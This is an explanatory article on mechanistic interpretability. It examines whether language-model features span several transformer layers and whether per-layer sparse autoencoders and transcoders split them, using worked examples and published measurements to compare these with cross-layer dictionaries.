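# Features that span several transformer layers, and the case against single-layer sparse dictionaries

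## Transformers, sparse dictionaries and the argument for joining layers

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. With language models, the first step is usually to break the network's activity into parts that a person can understand. The standard tool is the sparse dictionary, a much simpler network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a short list of active units. Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each layer they study, but a large model has dozens of layers, and nothing in its training confines a concept to one of them. Critics argue that several layers often carry, strengthen or compute the same concept, so per-layer dictionaries split what should be one unit into many. They propose using a single dictionary that covers many layers. Their argument is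 also relevant to a wider dispute about whether the known failures of sparse dictionaries come from the structure of the models or from methods that are still immature.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give each token that position has access to, then mixes the tokens' vectors using those weights. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get values for a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original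 size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Each one adds its output to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

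where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which mostly rescale the vector.) Because the stream is a sum, whatever an early layer writes stays there for every later layer to read, unless some layer writes its opposite. Much of the argument about layers comes down to this one fact.

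### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes, such as the text being in French or a word being a surname. Most work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. This assumption holds well for some features, but others seem to need curved or many-dimensional structures. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activation both predict the property and have a causal effect on the behaviour associated with it.

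Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find features by looking at single neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by using overlapping directions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

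Sparsity makes the interference between overlapping features tolerable. If each feature is absent from most inputs, two overlapping ones rarely occur together, and a nonlinear readout can suppress the small errors that remain. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

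Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so neither observation proves that superposition occurs.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, one can try to learn that set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary trained to reconstruct the activations at one site from a few active latents, which are the units of the dictionary. Many papers also call latents "features", but that assumes each latent matches something the model represents, which is the question at issue here.

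An SAE has two parts. The encoder holds one vector and one bias for each latent; it takes the dot product of that vector with the input $x$, adds the bias, and sets negative results to zero. The outcome is the latent's activation, $f_i$. The decoder holds another vector for each latent, $d_i$, and rebuilds the input as $\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

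averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder vector at one or multiply each $f_i$ in the penalty by that length. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking its activations and stretching its decoder vectors to match.

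A small example shows the two terms pulling against each other. Take a stream with three dimensions and a dictionary of five latents, with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and no constant. On some token the model's vector is (1.9, 3.5, 1.6). Suppose that the encoder gives the fourth latent an activation of 3, the fifth an activation of 2, and the others zero. The decoder then returns

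3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 3.6, 1.6).

The reconstruction error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, so the loss is 0.52. The first three latents could have rebuilt the vector exactly, but their activations would have summed to 7, for a loss of 0.70. Training therefore favors the slightly inaccurate description with two active latents over the exact one with three. Even in this small example there is interference, because the fourth and fifth decoder vectors overlap. Projecting the input onto the fourth gives 3.94, when the right activation is 3. The encoder has separate vectors and biases to correct for this overlap.

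A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Researchers report L0 but mostly train on the sum of activations instead, because a count has no useful gradient. (Some newer designs avoid this substitute by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.) In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A few hundred latents per token therefore account for most of the variance at that layer, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

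### Per-layer transcoders

An SAE describes what is in the stream at one site. It cannot easily show how an MLP turned the contents before it into the contents after it, because a latent's direction typically involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The per-layer transcoder (PLT) addresses this. It is a sparse dictionary that reads one MLP's input and predicts that same MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

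$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ are the activations of its latents. Apart from its target, the set-up is the same as for an SAE.

The change of target makes connections between latents easy to trace. When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct influence of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. Only the activation varies with the text, so the dot product, which is fixed by the trained weights, describes a connection that holds for all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues examined one latent in the small model GPT-2 whose encoder vector aligned best with tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests from the weights alone that it responds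 to Polish and similar surnames.

Transcoder latents seem roughly as interpretable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. The difference means little with samples this small.

To cover a whole model, researchers usually train one dictionary for each layer independently, whichever kind of dictionary they use. The loss at layer 7 doesn't depend on the dictionary at layer 6, so latent 500 in one has no relation to latent 500 in the other. The two dictionaries may also divide the same information into latents differently. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer and the same data often share fewer than half of their latents if they start from different random initializations, according to Barez and colleagues.

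### How the worry about layers arose

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first applications of dictionary learning to a transformer. It fitted a single dictionary to vectors pooled from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model whose vectors have 768 dimensions. Yun and colleagues reasoned that because each layer adds to the output of the layers below, the vector at any layer should be a sum of contributions from all of those layers, so one dictionary should work for every layer.

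For each latent they then averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer and plotted the averages as a curve. The curves were fairly smooth, with some latents peaking early and fading slowly and others building up gradually towards the higher layers. The same plot for the raw coordinates of the vectors showed no particular pattern. Smoothness alone is weak evidence that several layers work on a feature, because the layers add to a running sum, and a vector written by one layer stays in that sum even if no later layer changes it. Latents that became more selective with depth are stronger evidence. One of them responded to the word "left". At layer 0 it responded about equally to every sense of the word, at layer 2 it had begun to favour the verb (as in "they left the house"), and by layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb. Using its activation at layer 4 alone to separate the verb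 from the other uses gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, as good as a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Another latent, for runs of adjectives, appeared at layer 4 and became reliable only at layer 8.

The method gave each latent one fixed direction across all twelve layers, so a single latent could not represent a feature whose direction changed from layer to layer.

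The SAE work that followed mostly studied one layer at a time, and features that span layers came up again as a limitation. Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they believed many features in large models were in "cross-layer superposition", where several layers act in parallel, like one wide layer, to compute a feature that none of them computes alone. They reasoned that training rewards a model for computing a feature, largely regardless of which layer does it, so the work can end up "smeared" over several.

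Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream for their SAEs partly to avoid the problem of features smeared across layers. If layers 3, 4 and 5 each write part of a feature, the parts add up in the stream, and an SAE placed after layer 5 may capture the whole feature. An SAE placed after layer 4 will miss layer 5's part, and an SAE at any site will miss whatever later layers add. They called the issue "very fundamental" and expected it to be especially awkward for transcoders, because each transcoder works with only one MLP's output. These views were informed suspicion, and they did not measure how common the smearing is.

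Two months later Chris Olah, of the same team, listed the field's next obstacles in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier Olah would have named superposition as the most important open problem, but sparse dictionaries had since brought enough progress on its basic form that it seemed time to look beyond it.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents read from and write to several layers at once. They wrote that, to their knowledge, Yun and colleagues were the first to track unsupervised features across layers. They also reported early experiments with the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

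### The argument in four premises

The case for joining layers, as it stands in that note and in the work that took it up, comes apart into four claims.

1. Many features span several layers, in that more than one layer carries them or helps to compute them. The structure of the residual stream makes this plausible. Lindsey and colleagues point out that two successive layers are almost parallel branches, which differ from truly parallel ones only in that the earlier can also influence the later. A model with more layers than a computation has steps could easily spread one step over two of them.

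2. A dictionary trained on a single layer therefore splits such a feature or misses it. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three of the five. Separate dictionaries would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for three features, and a diagram of the causes would fill up with arrows that mean only that a feature is still there. Where each layer holds just a fragment of a feature, a dictionary may find no clean latent at all.

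3. A dictionary trained jointly on many layers recovers each such feature as one latent. In the hypothetical case it would ideally find three latents and a very simple diagram.

4. That latent corresponds to something the model uses. Without this, the joint dictionary is a compact summary of the activations and may be a poor guide to the computation.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. Features might persist through many layers yet do little harm to per-layer dictionaries, if someone could match the duplicate latents after training. Lindsey and colleagues accept that this might work in theory but doubt it would in practice, because SAE training is so variable. The training objective also partly explains why joint dictionaries succeed at merging latents. A joint dictionary incurs a smaller penalty when one latent replaces several that are active on the same tokens,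 so it will tend to merge them whether or not they function as a single feature in the model.

The claim that the network uses a latent is the hardest to establish. As Shi and colleagues note, a latent that people can describe well may play no part in the network's computation. Interventions provide partial evidence. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for insecure code to five times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Later layers evidently respond to that direction when it is strongly amplified, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it in ordinary operation.

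Joining layers can also misrepresent how the model computes. A latent that reads at layer 1 and writes directly to layer 10 lets an analyst skip the layers in between, which is much of its appeal for simplifying circuits. In the model, whatever reaches layer 10 has passed through those layers, any of which may have altered it. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal description their approach provides "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

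## What it means for a feature to span several layers

The first premise, that many features span several layers, conflates five different situations. All five can look alike in a plot of a feature's strength against depth, but they cause different problems for a dictionary, and one of them involves more than one feature. In the definitions below, $f$ is a feature's value on some token (zero if the property is absent), and $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors in the residual stream.

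### Five situations

The simplest way for a feature to span several layers is for one layer to write $fu$ to the residual stream and no later layer to change it. If layer 3 writes $2u$ at every surname, the residual stream's component along $u$ is still 2 at layer 30.

In amplification, a later layer reads $f$ along $u$ and writes more of it along $u$, which raises the component from $f$ to $(1+c)f$ for some positive $c$. Layer 3 might write $2u$ and layer 8 add another $u$, for a total of $3u$. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a long chain of amplification. They gave a language model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and used per-layer transcoders to trace which latents influenced the answer. One path was seven steps long and consisted entirely of latents for Copenhagen.

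In drift, a later layer re-encodes the same content along another direction. Suppose a feature with value 1 starts out as the vector (1, 0), and a later layer reads it and adds (−0.4, 0.8). The stream now carries (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length and appears on the same tokens, but a readout along the old direction returns only 0.6. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely mechanism when they trained a crosscoder on what one MLP receives and what it writes back. In a distinct group of latents, each had sizeable decoder vectors at both sites, but the two vectors were only weakly aligned on average. The MLP seems to write many features back along a different direction without any nonlinear change.

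Joint computation is the case that Templeton and colleagues called cross-layer superposition. Several layers each compute a share of $f$ from what was in the stream before the first of them. None of them uses another's share, and only the sum of the shares equals $fu$. Take a feature whose value is the size of some signed quantity $x$, so that $f = |x|$. One neuron cannot compute this, but two can, because

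$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

where ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. If the first neuron is in layer 3, the second is in layer 4, and both write along $u$, then the stream carries $|x|$ after layer 4. Layer 3 contributes nothing when $x$ is negative, and layer 4 contributes nothing when it is positive.

The last situation is the multi-step circuit, which contains several features. An earlier layer writes an intermediate feature $g$ along $v$, and a later layer reads $g$ and transforms it into a new feature $f$ along $u$. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be inputs that are either 0 or 1. Layer 3 computes $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Layer 4 computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(g + c - 1)$, which is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. When $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0, $g$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, so $g$ and $f$ are different properties.

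Ameisen and colleagues describe a real model that completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In their graph, latents for each word promote latents for writing that word's initial in the right place, and these promote a latent for writing "DAG".

A single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$ has the same output as the two-step circuit for every combination of 0s and 1s, so we cannot tell from outputs alone which circuit a network contains. This is why a cross-layer transcoder can match a model's outputs while skipping one of its steps.

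The five situations can also occur together. In the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen latents activate a latent for Denmark, and then Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer. Each feature grows stronger with depth, partly through the other, so the chain is both amplification and a multi-step circuit. This happens in the replacement model built from transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether it also happens in the original model.

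### Two layers as almost parallel branches

Joint computation may sound contrived, since layers run one after another. The argument that it is natural starts from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Leave out attention and normalisation, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the MLPs of two successive layers. If the stream enters as $h$, it leaves as

$$h + m_1(h) + m_2\big(h + m_1(h)\big)$$

Two layers that ran in parallel would give $h + m_1(h) + m_2(h)$, while two layers in sequence give $h + m_1(h) + m_2(h + m_1(h))$. The only difference is that the second MLP in the sequence also receives the first MLP's output. This input is the only link between the almost parallel branches that Lindsey and colleagues describe.

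Suppose that the link between two MLP layers makes no difference to some computation. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons, so the two layers behave like a single MLP that contains both sets of neurons, and it no longer matters which neuron is in which layer. A model with 100 layers has far more layers than a five-step computation has steps, so it can spread a step over several layers. Some networks have literal parallel branches, and researchers already fit one dictionary to all the branches together, which is a precedent for the crosscoder.

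This shows only that the arrangement is possible. How far real layers depart from it is a matter of the size of

$$\delta(h) = m_2\big(h + m_1(h)\big) - m_2(h)$$

which is the part of the second layer's output that depends on the first layer's. If $\delta$ is zero, there is no handoff between the layers and they compute independently. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this term in seven trained models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, using whole layers (attention and MLP together) in place of the MLPs. For neighbouring layers its average size was between 52% and 80% of the size of the later layer's actual output, up from 30% to 43% in the earliest available version of each model. The percentages compare lengths of vectors, so they are not shares of the output.

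Kim and Lim then subtracted the term while the model ran. This multiplied perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 6.6 to 14.5 in the five Pythia models. Subtracting a random vector of the same length multiplied it by 2.1 to 3.5. Subtracting the term raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector in every model, though the gap was much smaller in Amber-7B (a factor of 2.3 against 1.2).

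So neighbouring layers, as a whole, are far from parallel. This is evidence against the view that a deep model is mostly a few very wide layers, each split across several actual layers. Neighbouring layers could still compute individual features jointly, because a layer that handles thousands of features may depend on the previous layer for some and work in parallel with it on others. The term also combines every kind of dependence, since amplification, relaying, multi-step circuits and the rescaling of the stream by normalisation all increase it.

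### A gate that no single layer contains

The clearest example of joint computation is a network that someone could build by hand. It starts from a task that Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call the universal AND in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The inputs are $m$ features, each 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. The network must compute the AND of every pair, meaning that for each pair, a weighted sum of its neurons is approximately 1 if both features are 1 and approximately 0 otherwise.

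The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of inputs uses one neuron per pair, with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. Hänni and colleagues showed that far fewer are enough. In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are present. One reads the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons that connect to both inputs.

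The proof concerns very large $m$, but a small example shows why the method works. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1. Any two inputs then share about ten neurons. If only those two inputs are present, all ten neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is present along with an unrelated third input, a neuron among the ten is active only if it also connects to the third input. About one in ten do, so the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. These errors would add up if many inputs were present at once, so the method depends on sparse inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes the principle as reusing the same weights for unrelated calculations, and treats the final readout as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs.

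The 1,000 neurons can be spread over several layers. To do this, we divide the residual stream into two orthogonal subspaces, one for the inputs and one for the results, and give each neuron its own coordinate in the results subspace. We then assign the neurons at random to the MLPs of ten layers, 100 to each. Every neuron reads only from the input subspace, and no layer writes there, so each neuron receives the same input as it would in one wide layer. After the tenth layer, the results subspace contains the same 1,000 activations as before, and the same averages recover all 499,500 ANDs.

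In this network, the AND of inputs 12 and 700 depends on about ten neurons. That averages roughly one per layer, but a little over a third of the layers have none. Suppose layer 4 has exactly one, and that neuron also connects to input 45. When 12 and 45 are present without 700, the neuron outputs 1, just as it does when 12 and 700 are present. Layer 4's output therefore can't separate the two cases for this gate, although the average over all the gate's neurons separates them easily.

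The stream holds only a partial result until all the neurons have contributed. After layer 5, when about half have done so, the true pair gives a reading of about 0.5 and the false one still gives 0.1. The error is then a fifth of the true signal, and it falls to a tenth after layer 10. A dictionary fitted to the stream at layer 5 would have to describe partial sums like these.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that sufficiently wide MLPs with random weights allow the same kind of readout. This makes it more plausible that trained networks contain such circuits, since training would not have to find a special arrangement of weights. But it also means an AND can be readable from a network that does not use it. Shi and colleagues found no published bound on how many features several layers could jointly hold, although such bounds exist for a single layer.

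Small trained networks do spread computations like this. For *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues trained one to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLPs. They scored each neuron's part in each function by multiplying how strongly that input affects it by how strongly it affects the matching output. Neurons from both MLPs had large scores for individual functions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) extends the set-up to 102 inputs and 51 neurons in three MLPs. The networks learned this arrangement in training, but the task favours it, since there are half as many neurons as functions and each function needs only one step. Braun and colleagues were also unsure whether their network relies on sparse inputs as the AND construction does.

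The blog post *some additional sae thoughts* describes another trained example, a residual network of MLPs that learned to map pairs of symbols to outputs. Its error fell almost linearly with depth in the later layers, and it got most individual examples right only near the end. The gradients of the correct output did not single out any layer as decisive. The post takes this as a sign that networks refine features layer by layer, with intermediate stages that may have no natural description. This example is harder to classify, because layers that each contribute a share in parallel would produce such an error curve, but so would a long series of steps in which every layer corrects the one before.

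### What a dictionary receives at each site

How much joint computation harms a dictionary depends on where the dictionary is placed in the model. In this invented example, the MLPs of layers 3, 4 and 5 all write along one direction $u$, and the stream has no component along $u$ before layer 3. The numbers are the contributions along $u$ on four tokens, one with the feature and three similar tokens without it.

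| Token | MLP 3 | MLP 4 | MLP 5 | Stream after layer 4 | Stream after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Look-alike A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Look-alike B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look-alike C | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A dictionary trained on the output of MLP 3 receives 1 on the token with the feature, a third of the final strength. It also receives 1 on look-alike A, so a latent along $u$ would be equally active on both and would probably look like a mix of two concepts to a person inspecting it. The same happens at MLP 4 with look-alike B and at MLP 5 with look-alike C. More data would not help, because no single MLP's output along $u$ contains the distinction. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 5 receives 3 on the right token and 0 on the others, so it can represent the feature with one clean latent, even though it reads from a single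 site.

As Templeton and colleagues expected, the argument about joint computation is stronger against dictionaries trained on MLP outputs, including per-layer transcoders, than against SAEs on the residual stream.

Residual-stream SAEs only partly avoid this problem. Different features are completed at different layers, so at any site the dictionary must use some of its latents for partly computed features. A computation can also use a feature before it is complete. If layer 5's attention reads the feature before MLP 5 has added its share, it receives a value of 2 on the right token and 1 on look-alike A, while an SAE placed after layer 5 describes a later version that the attention never received. An SAE on the stream also cannot show which layers contributed to a feature.

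When a feature persists in the residual stream, separate SAEs must each learn it again. Later MLPs do not write it, so the transcoders for those layers don't have to reproduce it. When later MLPs amplify a feature, both methods learn duplicates, because each of those MLPs writes the feature again. This is why one set of per-layer transcoders needed a chain of Copenhagen latents. When a feature drifts, its copies have different decoder vectors, so comparing directions is not enough to match them.

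### Telling the cases apart

A feature that grows steadily stronger with depth could be computed jointly by several layers, or produced by one layer and amplified by the next. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own crosscoder results, where many latents gained strength gradually across layers. Two further tests help distinguish these explanations.

The first test compares directions. If an earlier layer writes along a direction $v$ that is nearly perpendicular to the final direction $u$, it is probably not writing a weaker copy of the final feature. It may have written an intermediate feature that a later layer transforms. In the three-way AND, $g$ and $f$ can occupy perpendicular directions, and they activate on different sets of inputs.

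However, perpendicular directions do not prove that there is a multi-step circuit. A feature can keep the same content while its direction drifts until it is perpendicular to the original one, so one also has to check whether the two directions are active on the same tokens. Layers that compute a feature jointly can also write in perpendicular directions. In the ten-layer AND network, each neuron writes to its own coordinate, so the layers' shares are perpendicular to one another even though the network has no intermediate step. A single neuron's share has a cosine of only about 0.32 with the complete readout direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

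The second test stops the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output. The earlier layer runs as usual and its output stays in the stream, but the later layer computes $m_2(h)$ instead of $m_2(h + m_1(h))$. The AND network would work as before, because its neurons never read the results subspace. The three-way AND would fail completely, because with $a$, $b$ and $c$ all present, the second neuron would compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. In the amplification example, the total would fall from 3 to 2, so the feature would be weaker but still present.

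| Situation | What the later layer adds | Earlier direction against final one | Effect of cutting the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nothing | Same | None |
| Amplification | More along the same direction | Same | Feature weaker but present |
| Drift | The same content along another direction | Different, sometimes perpendicular | Content stays on the old direction |
| Joint computation | Another share of the sum | Anything from parallel to weakly aligned | None |
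| Multi-step circuit | A new feature | Often close to perpendicular | New feature disappears |

Blocking what an earlier layer passes to a later one is the better test of whether the later layer depends on the earlier one, because it acts on the computation directly. But this is hard to do cleanly in a language model. An MLP's output carries many features, and removing all of it blocks them all at once. Kim and Lim intervened at that scale, so their results measure how much the later layer depends on the earlier one but don't identify which features are involved. To test a single feature, an experimenter must remove only its direction from the later layer's input, which requires already knowing that direction. The direction usually comes from a sparse dictionary, and if that dictionary has split the feature or missed an intermediate one, the experimenter will remove the wrong thing.

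## Measurements of how long features last across layers

Researchers can test the first premise without a crosscoder by comparing a model's activations at different depths. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between the residual stream vectors at one token before and after a layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, averaged this similarity over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's mean vector. Activations at neighbouring layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models, as they had expected.

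This is weak evidence about single features, because the cosine compares sums of all the features, and the strongest dominate it. Suppose the stream holds one feature of strength 10 and 25 features of strength 1, all perpendicular. If a layer replaces the 25 weak features with new perpendicular ones of the same strength, the cosine is still 100/125 = 0.8, even though 25 of the 26 original features are gone. Activations in real models are also lopsided. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes two outlier dimensions in Pythia 12B that appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the stream from then on. Without them, the pattern of variation changes smoothly with depth, and layers look less alike the further apart they are.

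In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared what each layer adds with what was already there, by computing the cosine between the layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. They interpret a positive cosine as strengthening existing features, a negative one as erasing them, and zero as writing new ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, tested on ten maths problems, the layers in most of the first half of the network erased features, and near the middle the layers switched sharply to strengthening them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the switch at about the same relative depth in models of different sizes.

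The second half therefore looks like amplification on a large scale. But Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition may make this reading wrong, and that the cosine does not detect new features written at the same time. The cosine also has the same bias towards strong features. In the example above, if a layer doubled the strong feature and erased the other 25, its update would have a cosine of 0.6 with the stream and would count as strengthening.

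### One dictionary applied to every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a multi-layer SAE to follow individual latents across layers. It is an ordinary SAE trained on residual stream vectors from every layer, each treated as a separate example, so a token in a 24-layer model supplies 24 examples. Yun and colleagues had pooled layers in a similar way, but without an autoencoder. Each latent has the same direction at every layer, so one can track when it switches on and off as a token passes through the model.

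They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the main set-up, the dictionary had 64 latents for each dimension of the stream, and only the 32 strongest could be active on any one vector. It left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models and GPT-2, about as much as the single-layer SAEs they trained for comparison on the three smallest Pythias. The fit was worse for Gemma (21% unexplained) and Llama (30%), so the results for those two deserve less weight.

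For latent $j$ on token $t$, they turned the activations at the different layers into a probability distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the stream vector at layer $\ell$ and $h_j$ is the latent's activation on it. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer and grows as its activity spreads across more layers. Lawson and colleagues computed the variance for one latent on one token, one latent over all tokens, and all latents and tokens together.

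A latent that is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 5, equally strongly, on another has a variance in layer index of 0 on each token but 2.25 over both. A latent that is equally active at layers 2 through 5 on both tokens has a variance of 1.25, whether measured on each token or over both. Dividing the single-token variance by the variance over all tokens gives 0 for the first latent and 1 for the second.

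In the trained dictionaries, the average variance of one latent over all tokens was between 54% and 88% of the total variance, so most latents are active at many different layers. But the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens, so a latent is usually active at a single layer on a given token, and that layer differs from token to token.

Lawson and colleagues had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and remain active afterwards. If features simply persisted, latents would behave this way and the single-token ratio would be close to 1. Amplification, joint computation and each step of a multi-step circuit also leave their results in the residual stream. Short-lived latents are therefore unexpected in four of the five situations, unless something later removes or hides the feature, while the fifth, drift, predicts them directly.

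The smooth curves that Yun and colleagues found are compatible with short-lived latents, because the activations averaged in those curves can come from different tokens at different layers. A latent could have a broad, smooth curve and still be active at only one layer on each token. The high cosines between neighbouring layers are also compatible with short-lived latents. The variance ratios count every latent equally, so a few strong, lasting latents could keep the cosine high even if most latents are short-lived.

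The ratio alone doesn't quite support "a single layer", at least for the deeper models. If overall activity is even across 24 layers, the total variance is about 48, and a latent at 70% of that has a variance of about 34 over all tokens. If this latent is equally active at five neighbouring layers on each token, its single-token variance is only 2, or 6% of 34, which is well within the observed range. The ratio therefore rules out latents that last through most of the model, but not those that last for a few layers. Maps of individual prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", are better evidence for single layers, because most of the active latents in them appeared at only one layer.

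Whether features appear to last longer in larger models depends on the measure. The variance over all tokens rose with model size, but the entropy of the distribution over layers rose only slightly, and the share of layers where a latent is regularly active did not rise. All of these measures pool tokens, so none of them shows how long a latent stays on.

### Why latents might be short-lived

One reading is that the features last but their directions drift. Because each latent's direction is fixed, a drifting feature passes from one latent to another, so the dictionary makes a lasting feature look local. The crosscoder latents whose decoder vectors changed direction across an MLP suggest that such drift happens.

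Lawson and colleagues checked whether their dictionary had learned several versions of the same latent for different layers. They compared the cosine similarities between pairs of decoder vectors with those between random vectors and those in an artificial dictionary of noisy copies. Very similar pairs were rare, which rules out large numbers of near-parallel duplicates. But if a feature's direction changes enough between layers, its copies will have low cosine similarity and this check will miss them.

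On the other reading, the content itself changes because the model uses a feature for a few layers, then erases it or turns it into something else. The negative cosines in the first half of Llama fit this reading, and a multi-step circuit that cleaned up its intermediate features would produce the same short runs. In a dictionary with fixed directions, drift and a change of content both appear as one latent turning off and another turning on.

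A more mundane possibility is that features persist but drop out of the 32 strongest. The stream's vectors grow longer with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescaled them before passing them to the dictionary. If a vector becomes four times as long while a feature keeps its strength, the feature reaches the dictionary at a quarter of its former size and competes with everything that later layers have added. Yun and colleagues had similarly predicted that the model would carry an early feature to the end, but with a gradually declining weight as new features joined it. When Lawson and colleagues raised the limit above 32, latents did spread over more layers, at least up to a point. Those figures again pool all the tokens, so they are only weak evidence of how many lasting features the limit hides.

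### Aligning the layers first

If drift is the explanation, undoing it should make latents active at more layers. Lawson and colleagues expected this and tested it with the tuned lens, which uses a learned matrix and offset for each layer to convert that layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates. The lens's developers had trained these maps so that applying the model's output step to a converted vector would match the full model's next-token prediction. Lawson and colleagues converted each stream vector before the encoder and reversed the conversion after the decoder.

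The effect was modest and partly in the wrong direction. The variance of one latent over all tokens fell from at least 54% of the total to between 37% and 41%. The single-token ratio rose, and the maps of single prompts showed somewhat more spread, but most of the pattern remained. Part of the rise in the ratio is arithmetic, because its denominator is the variance over all tokens. The fall in that variance would raise the ratio by about a third even if latents lasted no longer on any token.

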